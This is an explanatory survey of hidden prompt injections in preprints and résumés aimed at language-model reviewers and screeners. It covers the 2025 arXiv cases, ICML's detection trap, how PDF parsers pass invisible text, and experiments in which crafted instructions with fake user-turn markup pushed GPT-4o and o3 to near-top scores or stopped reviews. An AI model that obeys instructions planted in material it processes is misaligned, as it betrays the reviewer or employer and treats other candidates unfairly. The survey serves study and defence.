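# Hidden Instructions in Papers and Résumés: Measured Effects on Language-Model Reviewers

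## What hidden instructions are and how their effect is measured

A hidden instruction is text in a document that tells a language model how to judge the document but that human readers cannot see, such as white text on a white page. Language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Some scientists use them as language-model reviewers, to review or score manuscripts, sometimes against the rules of the journal or conference. Employers use them as language-model screeners, to score, sort or rank job applicants from their résumés. An author or applicant who expects a model to read the file can write instructions to it directly, and the person who uploads the file may never notice.

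### The preprints of July 2025

The practice became widely known on 1 July 2025, when Nikkei Asia's *'Positive review only'* (2025) reported hidden commands in 17 preprints on arXiv, an open repository where researchers post manuscripts before peer review. The lead authors worked at 14 institutions in eight countries, including Waseda University in Japan, KAIST in South Korea, Peking University, the National University of Singapore and Columbia University. Most of the papers were in computer science. The commands were one to three sentences long and were hidden in white or extremely small type.

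*Nature* ran its own search and found 18 preprints, with authors from 44 institutions in 11 countries, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Some Researchers Are Hiding Secret Messages in Their Papers*. The number of papers is almost the same, so the difference in the number of institutions probably comes from counting every author's affiliation rather than only the lead author's.

Lin (2026) gives the fullest catalogue in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, which also found 18 papers and sorted them by their hidden instructions. Ten told the model to give a positive review, and two of those also told it not to mention negatives. Three told it to recommend acceptance for the paper's contributions, rigour and novelty. Two combined these instructions. The remaining three dictated an outline of the whole review, listing strengths to praise and small, easily fixed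 weaknesses to admit. The first ten are generic commands, which ask for a favourable review as a whole. The three outlines are closer to field-specific instructions, which target one part of the output, such as the rating or the number of weaknesses.

Much of the wording was identical across papers, which Lin takes as a sign that authors copied it from one another. Smithsonian magazine, following *Nature*, mentions a possible origin in a November 2024 social media post by Jonathan Lorraine, a research scientist at Nvidia, who suggested hiding "extra guidance" for language-model reviewers in one's paper.

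Eighteen is a lower bound. Lin's searches of four other preprint servers turned up nothing, but conference submissions are not public, and an author can put a command in the submitted PDF and remove it before posting the paper elsewhere. In the Blog of the APA's *LLM Usage and Manipulation in Peer Review*, the computer scientist Nil Mamano explains that arXiv encourages authors to upload their papers' source files, lets anyone download them and keeps every old version, so the commands outsiders found were presumably ones that authors had forgotten to delete. The Star's *‘Give a positive review’* (2025) reported that the Singapore paper's second version on arXiv still showed the command but the third did not, which fits this account.

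A KAIST associate professor who co-authored one of the manuscripts called the insertion inappropriate and told Nikkei Asia that the paper, due to be presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), would be withdrawn. The National University of Singapore confirmed that its researchers' paper contained hidden text, and that paper was also withdrawn from peer review. Wu (2025) reports in *Researchers are cheating peer review by hiding AI prompts in papers* that Frank Rudzicz of Dalhousie University, a co-author of two of the papers, said a colleague had added the commands without his knowledge.

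Others defended what they had done. A Waseda professor described the hidden text to Nikkei Asia as "a counter against 'lazy reviewers' who use AI". Defenders argue that many conferences forbid reviewers to use AI, so the command can only affect a review that breaks the rules. An anonymous author whose submission a conference had rejected over a hidden command told the Blog of the APA that it was like putting hot sauce in your lunch at work to catch a colleague who steals it, which does nothing unless someone steals it. But hot sauce only hurts the thief, whereas a favourable review helps the author against everyone else who submitted a paper.

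Lin similarly objects that a real trap would use a neutral or plainly absurd instruction, such as to review a different paper, whereas all the commands in the catalogue favour the author. The anonymous author partly conceded this, but replied that a reviewer who notices an absurd output can work around the trap. ICML weakened that reply in 2026 by building a trap that was both neutral and discreet. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes how the organisers hid in each submission an instruction to include two phrases, drawn at random from a dictionary of 170,000, in any review. They flagged 795 reviews by people who had agreed not to use language models, checked each one by hand, and rejected 497 papers belonging to 398 of those reviewers. In the organisers' tests shortly before the submission deadline, most models followed the hidden instruction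 more than 80% of the time.

Traps of this kind can mislead human reviewers. NeurIPS, another machine-learning conference, planted similar instructions in 2026. One of its reviewers, Sören Auer, told The Transmitter that he had at first rejected a paper because he thought its authors had written the hidden text (*Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews*, 2026).

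The conferences judged hidden text by its purpose. In a 2025 statement, which Willison (2025) reproduces, ICML calls a hidden command that seeks a favourable review misconduct, even where reviewers may not use language models. It compares this to offering a bribe, which is misconduct even though reviewers may not take one. The statement accepts hidden text meant to detect reviewers' use of language models. The 2026 policy of the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) also classes hidden instructions to language models as research misconduct, according to *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026).

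### Why a model may obey the document it reads

A language model receives its request and its material as one stream of text. In *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications*, Keuper (2025) first gave the model a reviewing prompt, the request that a reviewer or employer gives the model, which described the venue and the rating scale. The paper followed as plain text, with the hidden instruction placed in front of it. In plain text, a sentence written in white looks like any other. Chat systems mark which part comes from the user and which from a file, but Collu, Salviati and colleagues (2025) point out in *Publish to Perish* that models cannot reliably tell system instructions, user queries and outside data apart.

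Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection, meaning that the instructions reach a model through material it was asked to process rather than from its user. Lin dates the wider concern to March 2023, when the researcher Arvind Narayanan showed that hidden text on a personal web page could lead Microsoft's Bing chatbot to make false statements.

Hiding an instruction from people is separate from getting a model to obey it. *ResumeShield* (2026), a study of résumé screening, attributes the weakness solely to text from an untrusted candidate reaching the channel through which the model takes instructions, and treats every method of concealment as a means of delivery. White text is meant to hide the instruction from human readers. A model may also read an instruction without following it. When Collu and colleagues asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, whether a test paper contained a hidden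 instruction, it answered yes, although the same instruction had hardly changed its reviews. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) notes in its overview of the larger evaluations that models differ greatly in whether they follow such instructions.

### The older résumé trick

Job applicants were already hiding text in their résumés before language models began reading them. *Job seekers are using tricks like the 'white font' hack* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024) describes how applicants copy keywords from the job posting into the résumé in tiny white letters, so that software searching for those words finds a better match. The trick was years old and becoming popular again. Tomas Chamorro-Premuzic of the staffing firm ManpowerGroup thought it might account for 10% or 15% of the variability between an accepted résumé and a rejected one, but this estimate did not come from an experiment.

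Hidden keywords are false evidence, and they work even on a program that only counts words. A hidden instruction leaves the evidence unchanged and is meant to change how the model judges it. A model that ignored every instruction in a document could therefore still credit an applicant with skills from an invisible list.

Mu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *AI Security Beyond Core Domains*, therefore test the two separately and add fabricated experience as a further type. Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*, compare a sentence that praises the candidate with one that directs the model's decision. Neither adds a qualification, and the first gives no command. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, examined some 200,000 real résumés and found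 hidden text in about 1% of them. Over 90% of that text contained no explicit instruction.

### What the experiments count

Experiments on manuscripts mostly report either a change in the mean rating or a change in the acceptance rate. The change in mean rating is the average score with the hidden text minus the average without it. Its size depends on the rating scale. The ICLR form that Keuper used allows only six values: 1 (strong reject), 3 (reject), 5 (borderline reject), 6 (borderline accept), 8 (accept) and 10 (strong accept). Moving up one step therefore adds one point between 5 and 6 but two points anywhere else. The acceptance rate is the share of papers that the model rates borderline accept or higher (6 or above on this form), not the share that a conference accepts.

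The attack success rate is the share of trials in which the model did what the hidden text asked, and each study defines that for itself. Mu and colleagues have the model place a résumé at one of three levels, no match (0), potential match (1) or strong match (2), and compute

Δ = level with the added text − level of the same résumé unaltered.

An attack succeeds if Δ is greater than zero, so it can never succeed on a résumé that already counts as a strong match. *ResumeShield* likewise scores an attack by whether the screening outcome changed, not by whether the hidden text was present. For hidden instructions to include something recognisable, such as a mention of an irrelevant theorem, Collu and colleagues base the success rate on how many reviews contain it. For hidden text meant to improve a rating, they compare ratings instead.

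Rank gain applies when a model ranks candidates against each other. Baxi and colleagues define it as the résumé's rank without the added text minus its rank with the text, where rank 1 is best. A candidate who moves from seventh place to third has a rank gain of 4. The average rank in a pool of ten is 5.5, so text that always moved a candidate to first place would have a rank gain of 4.5, averaged over all ten candidates.

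All of these measures need a baseline, the result that the same model gives the same document without the hidden text. A favorable review of a paper with a hidden command is weak evidence that the command worked, because many models rate papers generously without one. In a small test by Collu and colleagues, one of the commands found in 2025 barely changed GPT-4o's ratings, which were already about 8 out of 10. In Keuper's experiment, one model rated 99% of papers at or above borderline accept with nothing added, so the acceptance rate could rise by only one percentage point.

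Experiments also need repeated runs, since a model can give the same paper different ratings. Collu and colleagues ran every combination of paper, reviewing prompt and hidden text ten times, each in a fresh conversation. Their main experiment used 26 rejected papers, four reviewing prompts and five hidden texts, for a total of 5,200 queries, plus 1,040 for the unmodified papers. The baseline ratings had a standard deviation of 0.68 points across papers, prompts and repeats, so a half-point rise in one review could easily be chance.

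The order in which the model reads the résumés adds noise to rankings. Baxi and colleagues shuffled that order in every round and averaged over 100 rounds when one candidate used the added text, and over 30 when several did. Besides the rank gain, they report how often a résumé rose at all, which can be high by chance alone. If a model ranked ten equal résumés at random, independently with and without the text, any given résumé would rank higher with the text in 45% of rounds, while its average rank gain would be close to zero.

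Even with a sound baseline and plenty of runs, the choice of measure can change how large an effect looks. Suppose a model rates every paper 5, borderline reject, and a hidden line moves every rating to 6, borderline accept. The mean rises by one point, while the acceptance rate goes from 0 to 100%. Two studies of these invented reviews could both be correct, with one reporting a small shift and the other total control. If every paper instead started at 6 and moved to 8, the mean would rise by two points and the acceptance rate would stay at 100%.

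| Invented example | Every paper moves from 5 to 6 | Every paper moves from 6 to 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Change in mean rating | +1 point | +2 points |
| Acceptance rate | 0% to 100% | 100% to 100% |
| Attack success rate, if any rise counts | 100% | 100% |
| Attack success rate, if the paper must reach 8 | 0% | 100% |

The larger shift in points does not change the acceptance rate. The attack success rate for the first set is either 0 or 100%, depending on how the experimenter defines success.

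## How hidden text gets from the file to the model

Suppose an author adds a line of white text above the title of a paper and saves the paper as a PDF. The file stores drawing commands rather than a picture of the page. These commands specify which characters to draw, where to put them, and in what font and colour. A PDF viewer follows them and draws white letters on a white background, so the reader sees an empty margin.

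Software can prepare the file for a language model in two ways. One is text extraction, which goes through the commands and collects the characters. A simple extractor collects white characters like any others, so it returns the hidden line along with the title. The other is to render the page as an image, as a viewer does, and then read the image with either optical character recognition (OCR), which turns pictures of letters into text, or a model that accepts images. The white line doesn't show up in the image, so neither can read it.

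Liu and Ming (2026) explain in *What Users See Is Not What Models Read* that the PDF format separates drawing a page from extracting its text by design, partly to support searching, copying and accessibility. The standard predates language models and does not require the drawn page and the extracted text to match.

Extraction also removes any sign that a sentence was invisible, so a filter applied afterwards can only assess what the sentence means. PromptGuard, a program that detects injected instructions, missed many of them in the extracted text that Thienpreecha and Subramanian (2026) tested in *CrackedPDFs*.

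### Ways of hiding text

The most common way to hide text is to give it the same colour as its background, according to *PhantomLint* (2025). Authors can also make the text too small to read, place it outside the visible part of the page, or put it under an image or in a layer that is switched off. The characters remain in the file in every case.

Altered fonts can also change what the model receives. A PDF font contains the shapes of the letters, and extraction software can use a separate table to look up which letter each shape stands for. If the table is wrong, the model receives different words from the ones people see. A filter for invisible text finds nothing to remove, because all the text on the page is visible. Extraction can also change the order of the text on a page with columns, because some extractors follow the order in which the file stores the fragments, which may differ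 from the order in which a person reads them.

Extractors differ in which hidden text they copy. Liu and Ming made 25 one-page PDFs, each with a different mismatch between the displayed page and its text, and ran them through 16 programs. Ten of these can both draw a page and extract its text. Nine of the ten extracted white text and all ten extracted text of almost no size, but only three extracted text that lay off the page. Adobe Acrobat had the fewest mismatches of the ten, on 9 of the 25 files, and Pdfium had the most, on 22.

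### Keuper's parser test

In September 2025 Keuper tested whether the simplest kinds of hidden text survive this stage in tools that a reviewer might use. He put a line before the title of a paper in the ICLR template, in ordinary black, in white, or in tiny type. He then gave the PDFs to two chat services and two parsers, which are programs that turn a file into text for a model. The parsers were PyMuPDF, a software library, and Mistral OCR, a commercial tool that he tested once on the PDF and once on an image of the page.

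| Did the line get through? | ChatGPT (web) | Gemini (web) | PyMuPDF | Mistral OCR, from PDF | Mistral OCR, from image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| White | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Tiny | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |

Every tool returned the black line, so the losses in the other rows come from the concealment, not the text's position. The two Mistral columns are especially useful to compare because they test the same product. Despite its name, Mistral OCR returned the white line when given the PDF, so it must have used the characters stored in the file.

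Keuper could read the output of PyMuPDF and Mistral OCR directly. ChatGPT and Gemini do not show the text they pass to the model, so he asked each a question about the content of the uploaded file. He concluded from the answers that Gemini's web service appeared to read pages as images.

### The disagreement about Gemini

Collu and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Flash by hand between March and August 2025. Their first hidden instructions had little effect, but when they asked whether a word from the hidden text appeared in the PDF, Gemini said it did. They took this to mean that the text was reaching the model but was in the wrong format for it.

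Asking a chatbot whether a file contains a certain word gives only weak evidence about what its parser extracted. Including the word in the question can lead the model to answer yes even if it never received that word. The model can also answer no about text it did receive, for instance because it interprets the question as being about the visible page. A better test would also ask the same question about a copy of the file without the hidden text. The tool names that a service displays can mislead too. Liu and Ming describe a case in which the web chat of Kimi, a Chinese model, displayed the name of one extraction program and then gave an answer inconsistent with the use of that program.

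However, Collu and colleagues have stronger evidence than Gemini's answer of yes. After they changed the format of the instructions, 63% of Gemini's reviews of two test papers contained the Cyrillic letters specified in one hidden text, and 49% mentioned the irrelevant theorem specified in another. No reviews of the unaltered papers contained either. The hidden text therefore reached Gemini 2.5 Flash at least some of the time.

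Keuper may still be right about the service he tested. His results do not include the version of Gemini behind the web page, Google could have changed how it processed files between the two studies, and the studies used different files. But given later evidence, the most likely explanation for the different results is that Gemini has several ways of reading a PDF.

An early hint came from a developer's post on Google's forum, *Pricing inconsistencies with Documents/Images*. The developer sent a one-page PDF to a Gemini model through two Google services and compared the number of tokens, the small units of text or image data that models process and providers charge for. By subtraction, the page added 1,180 tokens on one service and 258 on the other. The developer guessed that the first service sent both an image and the extracted text, which would explain the difference but is unconfirmed.

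Liu and Ming tested this more carefully in 2026, on the models available in March. They hid a false statement or a false answer in files, then asked the models for an ordinary summary or an answer to a question about the document. They counted a mismatch between the file and the visible page if the model presented the hidden content as the document's own in at least one of ten attempts. They therefore didn't have to ask the model what it could see. They also ran 1,260 queries on copies without the mismatch, and none produced the hidden content.

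When accessed through Google's API, the connection software developers use, Gemini 3 accepted hidden content from 12 of the 25 files, including 10 of the 11 that used invisible text. It accepted none through the web chat. Liu and Ming then padded the files with harmless pages. The web chat still accepted none at 40 and 80 pages, but it accepted hidden content from 21 of the 25 files at 120 pages. They infer that the service had switched from page images to extracted text, without notifying the user.

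Few conference papers reach 120 pages, so this switch probably does not explain what Collu and colleagues saw in 2025. But it shows that one product can behave both the way Keuper described and the way they did.

Collu and colleagues also tried ChatPDF, which uses its own parser and passes the text to OpenAI's GPT models. It writes a short summary as soon as someone uploads a file, without a prompt. They tested three hidden texts, placing each in two papers and uploading each version three times. The text meant to distract the model from the paper altogether displaced the summary. The request for Cyrillic letters worked every time, and the request for the theorem worked in five of six uploads. The test was small and did not measure ratings, but the hidden text clearly survived a parser whose workings the experimenters did not know.

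### When a model only seems to resist

An instruction hidden in a PDF has to pass two stages, so its success rate is a product:

share of uploads in which it works = share in which the text arrives × share of those in which the model obeys.

If hidden text never reaches the model, the test will show no effect, even if the model would have followed the instruction every time. An experimenter who sees only the final review cannot tell whether the model received the instruction and did not follow it, or never received it. Repeating the test with the same instruction in black text helps separate the two. If the black version works and the white one does not, the parser is the more likely explanation.

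In Keuper's experiment on ratings, the instruction never had to pass through a parser, so the experiment measures only whether models obey an instruction that reaches them. Its results therefore overstate the danger for a reviewer whose service reads only page images.

Liu and Ming's comparison of developer and web access shows how much the first factor can vary. Their hidden content contained claims rather than instructions, so the counts below measure whether the claims reached the model and it treated them as true. They don't show whether the model would follow a hidden command.

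| Model | Mismatches that worked through the API (of 25) | Through web chat (of 25) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 15 | 19 |
| Grok 4.2 | 17 | 18 |
| GPT-5.4 | 21 | 19 |
| Gemini 3 | 12 | 0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 17 | 14 |
| Qwen (Qwen-Long by API, Qwen 3.5 on the web) | 17 | 13 |
| GLM-5.1 | 14 | 14 |

Web access is safer for some models and riskier for others. The company that hosts the model also matters. GPT-5.4 accepted content from 21 files through OpenAI's API but from 17 through Microsoft's Azure. Three Anthropic models of different sizes accepted content from the same 15 files, which suggests that they share a parser and that the parser largely determines the outcome.

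GPT-5.5 accepted content from 18 files, three fewer than GPT-5.4. Text of almost no size was among the three kinds of mismatch that stopped working, so a study that used tiny text might wrongly report that the newer model had learned to ignore hidden instructions. Liu and Ming attribute the change to the way OpenAI processes the file, since the other kinds of mismatch kept working.

### Reading pages as images, and what it costs

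If white and tiny text disappear from page images, a conference or an employer could keep that text from the model by giving it only images. Liu and Ming consider this the strongest defence against mismatches in the text layer, provided the service does it for every document, whatever its length.

In one study of 4,722 academic papers, rendering the pages as images and running OCR took more than 20 seconds per PDF on average on the test machine. The study's own scanner, which checks the file's structure for suspicious features, took less than 0.3 seconds.

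Estimates of how many tokens a PDF page uses vary. Anthropic's *PDF support* gives a range of 1,500 to 3,000 tokens for the text of a typical page, and Anthropic also charges for the page image. In *Gemini API*, a thread on a Google forum, Fredrik1 quotes Google's documentation as giving 258 tokens per page. At that rate his 1,400 pages should have come to about 361,000 tokens, but his request exceeded the limit of 1,048,576, which is roughly 750 per page. Someone replied that 258 is an approximate average for pages of plain text and that complex pages can need far more.

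OCR also makes mistakes. Collu and colleagues warn that a text-only transcript loses figures and other material that a reviewer needs, though a model that reads the page image would keep them. Using an image protects only against text that is absent from the image. Keuper expects slightly more elaborate injections to get past image parsing. Thienpreecha and Subramanian note that colour, resolution and layout all affect what OCR picks up, so software may still read a line that a reviewer overlooks.

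The services' documentation suggests that images often supplement the extracted text. Anthropic's current guide, whose examples use Claude Opus 5.5, describes converting each page to an image and giving the model both the image and the extracted text. White text would appear in the extracted text but not in the image. The model could in principle notice the difference, but the guide's steps don't include a check that the two agree. In the Claude app, the model gets visual elements only for PDFs of up to 100 pages and gets text alone for those of 101 to 1,000 pages, according to Anthropic's *What kinds of documents can I upload to Claude*.

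Google's *Document understanding* describes the Gemini API as using "native vision" to go beyond text extraction. This could mean that the model receives images instead of extracted text, or that it receives both. In Liu and Ming's tests, hidden text reached Gemini 3 through the API, which suggests that the model receives both.

Hidden text can also reach models that reviewers run on their own computers, which some may prefer because it keeps an unpublished manuscript off a company's servers. Liu and Ming tested two popular programs for running local models, Ollama and LM Studio, where they could inspect the model's input directly instead of inferring it from answers. For 16 of the 25 files in Ollama and 17 in LM Studio, the input contained text that differed from the visible page.

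## Wording: generic commands against instructions that fit the task

GPT-4o could detect one of the commands found in 2025 without acting on it. Collu and colleagues suspected that the wording was too weak to compete with the reviewer's own request, so they wrote new instructions. With these, GPT-4o gave scores of 9 or 10 out of 10 to papers that a leading conference had rejected.

### Four reviewing prompts and five hidden texts

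Collu and colleagues assume a reviewer who uploads the PDF to a chat service, asks for a review and relies on the answer without reading the paper. An author who hides text in the paper cannot know what prompt this reviewer will type. To get realistic prompts, Collu and colleagues surveyed researchers at four large European universities, asking what they would type if they had an ICLR paper to review and no time to do it.

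Four people replied. One was an associate professor who had reviewed more than 100 papers, and the others were doctoral students, two of whom had reviewed fewer than ten. Their shortest prompt had 130 words and told the model to have very high expectations. The longest had more than 1,000 words and defined every point on the rating scale. Four volunteers cannot represent reviewers in general, but their prompts differ widely and none came from the experimenters.

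Two of the five hidden texts were meant to raise the rating. Two others were meant to mark the review, so that the paper's authors could later prove a model had read the PDF. These were the request for Cyrillic letters, which look the same as the Latin ones they replace, and the request for the irrelevant theorem. The fifth text was meant to stop the model from writing a review.

Of the 18 hidden commands that Lin catalogued, 12 tell the model to ignore its previous instructions. Collu and colleagues instead worded their texts as additional wishes of the reviewer, which the model could satisfy while still writing the requested review. One of the two rating texts, called the preference instruction below, is written as if by the user, who would like the paper accepted with top scores. The other, the role instruction, casts the model as a reviewer who wants to accept the paper.

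Each text also began with an imitation of the markup that chat services use internally to show where a user's message starts. If the imitation works, the model treats the hidden sentence as part of the reviewer's request instead of part of the paper. Collu and colleagues did not know which markup the current models used, so they guessed and tested. They also found the wording through long trial and error. Their results therefore show what a persistent author could achieve, and a first attempt might do much worse.

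They entered about 9,000 requests by hand through the public chat services, as a reviewer would. The main test, on GPT-4o, used all 26 rejected papers, which came from ICLR. The tests on other models used only two of them.

### What happened to the ratings

| Model and papers | Average rating, unaltered | With the preference instruction | With the role instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 26 papers | 7.93 | 9.79 | 9.01 |
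| GPT-4o, 2 of these papers | 7.81 | 9.80 | 8.98 |
| o3, same 2 papers | 6.40 | 9.39 | 8.22 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, same 2 papers | 7.23 | 7.78 | 8.19 |

With the preference instruction, GPT-4o gave a 10 in 80% of its reviews and a 9 in the rest. The longest reviewing prompt reserved 10 for the top 2.5% of papers, those that could be considered for an award, but the average score under that prompt was still 9.92. The role instruction, which did not ask for the highest scores, produced a 9 in 97% of reviews. An author might prefer that result, since a reviewer is more likely to question a 10.

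Both instructions raised the average ratings of all 26 papers. Without hidden text, the averages ranged from 7.23 to 8.68, so GPT-4o distinguished between the papers to some extent. With the role instruction, every average lay between 8.98 and 9.08, which made the rating almost useless for telling papers apart. The reviewing prompt made little difference. With the preference instruction, averages ranged from 9.66 to 9.92 across the four prompts, and even the prompt that demanded very high standards didn't prevent the increase.

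These results are solid for GPT-4o as it was in mid-2025. The significance tests probably overstate the certainty, because ten reviews of the same paper are less informative than reviews of ten different papers. But the rise occurred in all 26 papers, so the conclusion hardly depends on the tests. The results for the other models are much less certain because they are based on two papers.

o3 is an OpenAI model that works through a problem in intermediate steps before it answers. It rated the two papers lower than GPT-4o did, with or without hidden text, but its ratings rose further: by 2.99 points under the preference instruction, against 1.99 for GPT-4o on the same papers. Collu and colleagues conclude that o3 is the more easily influenced of the two, and suggest that its reasoning may lead it to pay more attention to whatever the PDF contains.

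GPT-4o and o3 complied to a similar degree, measured by how much of the gap between a model's unaltered average and 10 each instruction closed. The preference instruction closed 91% of the gap for GPT-4o and 83% for o3, and the role instruction closed about half for both. The ratings alone don't show this similarity, because o3 started lower and had further to rise.

On Gemini 2.5 Flash, the role instruction raised ratings by 0.96 points and the preference instruction by 0.55. Collu and colleagues describe the attacks on Gemini as always successful, meaning that both rises were statistically significant, but the smaller rise is less than the standard deviation of Gemini's ratings of the unaltered papers (0.69). By contrast, the preference instruction worked better on both OpenAI models, so the best wording for one model may not be the best for another.

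The smaller rises do not establish that Gemini was better at resisting hidden instructions. Collu and colleagues had to change the markup for Gemini and suspect that a better version exists. Gemini therefore received a different, possibly less suitable text than the OpenAI models did.

Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 is missing from the table because its free version allowed only four exchanges about a PDF every four hours. Collu and colleagues used their few attempts to test the text meant to stop the review, so their study has no evidence on whether hidden text could raise Claude's ratings.

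### Marking the review, or stopping it

| Model and papers | Review contains the Cyrillic letters | Review mentions the theorem | Model writes no valid review |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 26 papers | 78% | 35% | 100% |
| GPT-4o, 2 of these papers | 93% | 35% | 100% |
| o3, same 2 papers | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, same 2 papers | 63% | 49% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, same 2 papers | Not tested | Not tested | 100% |

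GPT-4o mentioned the theorem in 80% of its reviews of one paper and 3% of its reviews of another. Collu and colleagues found that the first paper was strongly theoretical and the second was not, so mentioning a theorem would have seemed more natural in a review of the first. They suggest that an instruction works better when it suits the paper's content.

This is plausible, but they picked the two papers after seeing the results and did not test the idea on other papers. It also does not hold for o3, which mentioned the theorem in 99% of its reviews of the two papers it received.

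The reviewing prompt mattered more here than for the ratings. GPT-4o mentioned the theorem in 65% of reviews under the shortest prompt and in 17% to 28% under the other three. The shortest prompt required papers to make a theoretical contribution, which may have made a theorem seem relevant. But a reviewing prompt that strengthens one hidden instruction can weaken another. The shortest prompt also had the lowest success rate for the Cyrillic letters, at 58%, compared with 78% to 93% for the others.

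The attempts to stop the review give the clearest contrast between two wordings with the same aim. Collu and colleagues first tried a plain request not to review the paper, but the model wrote a normal review in all 80 attempts. The version that worked was an alarming personal statement, apparently from the user, that did not mention reviewing. The model responded to that statement instead of writing the review. GPT-4o produced no valid review in any of 1,040 attempts with this version.

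Repetition explains little of this text's success. The text appeared on every page, whereas the other four appeared only on the first, but it still worked 98% of the time when Collu and colleagues put it on the first page alone in two papers.

The statement at first had no effect on Claude Sonnet 4, even after dozens of changes to the markup. Collu and colleagues then rewrote the text in a format modelled on Anthropic's standing instructions to an earlier Claude model, and the new version stopped the review in all 40 attempts. If they had given up sooner, they could easily have concluded that the model was immune. On Gemini the statement worked in 35% of attempts overall but never under the longest reviewing prompt.

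An author who does not know which service the reviewer uses can include several versions of an instruction. When the same two papers contained the versions for all three companies' models, GPT-4o and Claude still never produced a review, and Gemini failed to produce one in 43% of attempts. Instructions with different aims can also be combined. When a paper contained both the request for Cyrillic letters and the preference instruction, 88% of GPT-4o's reviews had the letters, and every rating was a 10.

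### The commands found in real preprints

Collu and colleagues also tested five commands that authors had hidden in their preprints. They placed each command in the two papers and asked GPT-4o for ten reviews per paper under each of the four reviewing prompts, for a total of 80 reviews per command. The average ratings ranged from 7.74 to 7.88 with the commands, compared with 7.81 without them.

The difference was not statistically significant (p = .83), meaning that if the commands had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least this large 83% of the time. This does not prove the effect was zero, but the ratings varied so little from review to review that a rise of a quarter of a point would probably have shown up, at least for these two papers. The preference instruction had raised the same papers' ratings by two points.

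Collu and colleagues' test is too narrow to support their conclusion that the commands found in preprints did not meaningfully affect peer review. It covered one model and two papers, and the researchers who hid commands in real preprints could not choose which model their reviewers would use. Collu and colleagues also compared only the ratings. Some of the commands are instructions to leave out negatives, so a review with fewer criticisms but the same rating of 8 out of 10 would count as no effect.

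Their list of real commands was also incomplete. They tested a sixth text, a long outline of a favourable review from an experiment by Ye and colleagues, which raised the average to 8.58. They treated it as a laboratory attack, but Lin found the same outline in three of the 18 preprints. At least one of the texts hidden in real preprints could therefore raise GPT-4o's ratings.

Generic commands had an effect in other experiments. *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025) reports that a command to be positive and leave out negatives raised scores by an average of about 0.35 points across 1,441 papers. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* tested a similarly simple command on 12 models and found that it lifted low-rated papers to acceptance-level ratings in a substantial fraction of cases, though the effect differed sharply between model families. Generic wording alone therefore cannot explain why GPT-4o was unaffected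 in the test by Collu and colleagues.

### Why the five commands failed on GPT-4o

Collu and colleagues offer two reasons why the generic commands failed. The commands conflict with the reviewer's explicit request, and they lack the markup that makes hidden text look like a message from the user. Both reasons are reasonable, but the experiment did not test them separately. The successful instructions fit the request and had the markup, while the five failed commands had no markup and mostly told the model to disregard the request.

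One of the five commands makes the conflict explanation look incomplete. It asks only for a recommendation to accept, based on the paper's supposed merits, and doesn't order the model to ignore anything. A model could follow it and still complete the whole review form. Yet the average rating with this command was 7.88, practically the same as without it.

The evidence for markup comes from an ablation, an experiment that removes one component to see how much it contributed. Collu and colleagues removed the markup from two of their five texts and reran them on GPT-4o with the same two papers.

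| Hidden text | With markup | Without markup |
|---|---|---|
| Cyrillic letters, first paper | 90% | 0% |
| Cyrillic letters, second paper | 95% | 5% |
| Statement that stops the review, first paper | 100% | 93% |
| Statement that stops the review, second paper | 100% | 80% |

The markup was essential for the Cyrillic letters but made only a modest difference to the alarming statement. A request for odd letters has no obvious place in a scientific paper, so the model has little reason to follow it unless it appears to come from the user. A model may respond to a sign of personal distress, though, wherever it appears.

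Collu and colleagues did not repeat the ablation for the preference and role instructions, so it is unknown how much of the rise from 7.93 to 9.79 came from the wording and how much from the markup. The two results above are too different to suggest an answer. The long outline raised the rating by 0.77 points without any markup, but both shorter instructions had a larger effect.

To separate the explanations, researchers could run two more sets of reviews, one with the markup removed from the rating instructions and one with it added to the commands found in preprints. If those commands then began to work, their wording would matter less than Collu and colleagues suppose.

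A simpler possible explanation is that GPT-4o's usual reviews already satisfied the commands. It rated the unaltered papers at about 8, which the longest reviewing prompt defined as a clear accept. None of the five commands named a score, so GPT-4o could comply with a command to write a positive review or recommend acceptance without changing its rating. The preference instruction, however, called for the highest scores, which an 8 did not satisfy.

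The high starting point also left only about two points to gain, which limits the effect any wording could have. This limit cannot explain why the five commands had no effect, however, because the preference instruction gained nearly all of those two points on the same papers.

Papers that the model rates poorly would make a better test. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* measures the effect of its command only on papers the model rated below 8 without it, because a change is most likely to be visible there. Without a hidden instruction, most of GPT-4o's ratings of the two papers that Collu and colleagues used were already 8, so the same cutoff would have excluded those ratings.

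### When the reviewer asks for criticism

In a smaller experiment, Collu and colleagues made the reviewing prompt conflict directly with the hidden text by telling GPT-4o to reject the paper and write a plausible negative review. They submitted each of the two papers 20 times without hidden text, 20 times with the preference instruction, and 20 times with the role instruction.

The average rating was 3.23 for the unaltered papers, 3.58 with the preference instruction and 3.40 with the role instruction. Ratings had plenty of room to rise this time, and both instructions had the markup, so neither a high starting score nor missing markup can explain the failure. This is the best evidence in the study that a conflict with the reviewer's request can stop a hidden instruction from working.

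The small rises in the averages are also misleading. Only two of the 40 reviews with the preference instruction gave a very high score. If those two were 10s and the other 38 averaged the usual 3.23, the overall average would be 3.57, almost exactly what Collu and colleagues measured. The same calculation with a single 10 gives 3.40 for the role instruction. So the hidden text seems to have completely controlled the score in a few reviews and had no effect on the rest, rather than making GPT-4o slightly kinder in general.

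A reviewer could not use such a prompt as protection, because honest papers also get a 3. It is also an extreme case, since reviewers who want a careful assessment usually ask for both strengths and weaknesses. The four researchers' prompts asked for both, and the hidden instructions still worked.

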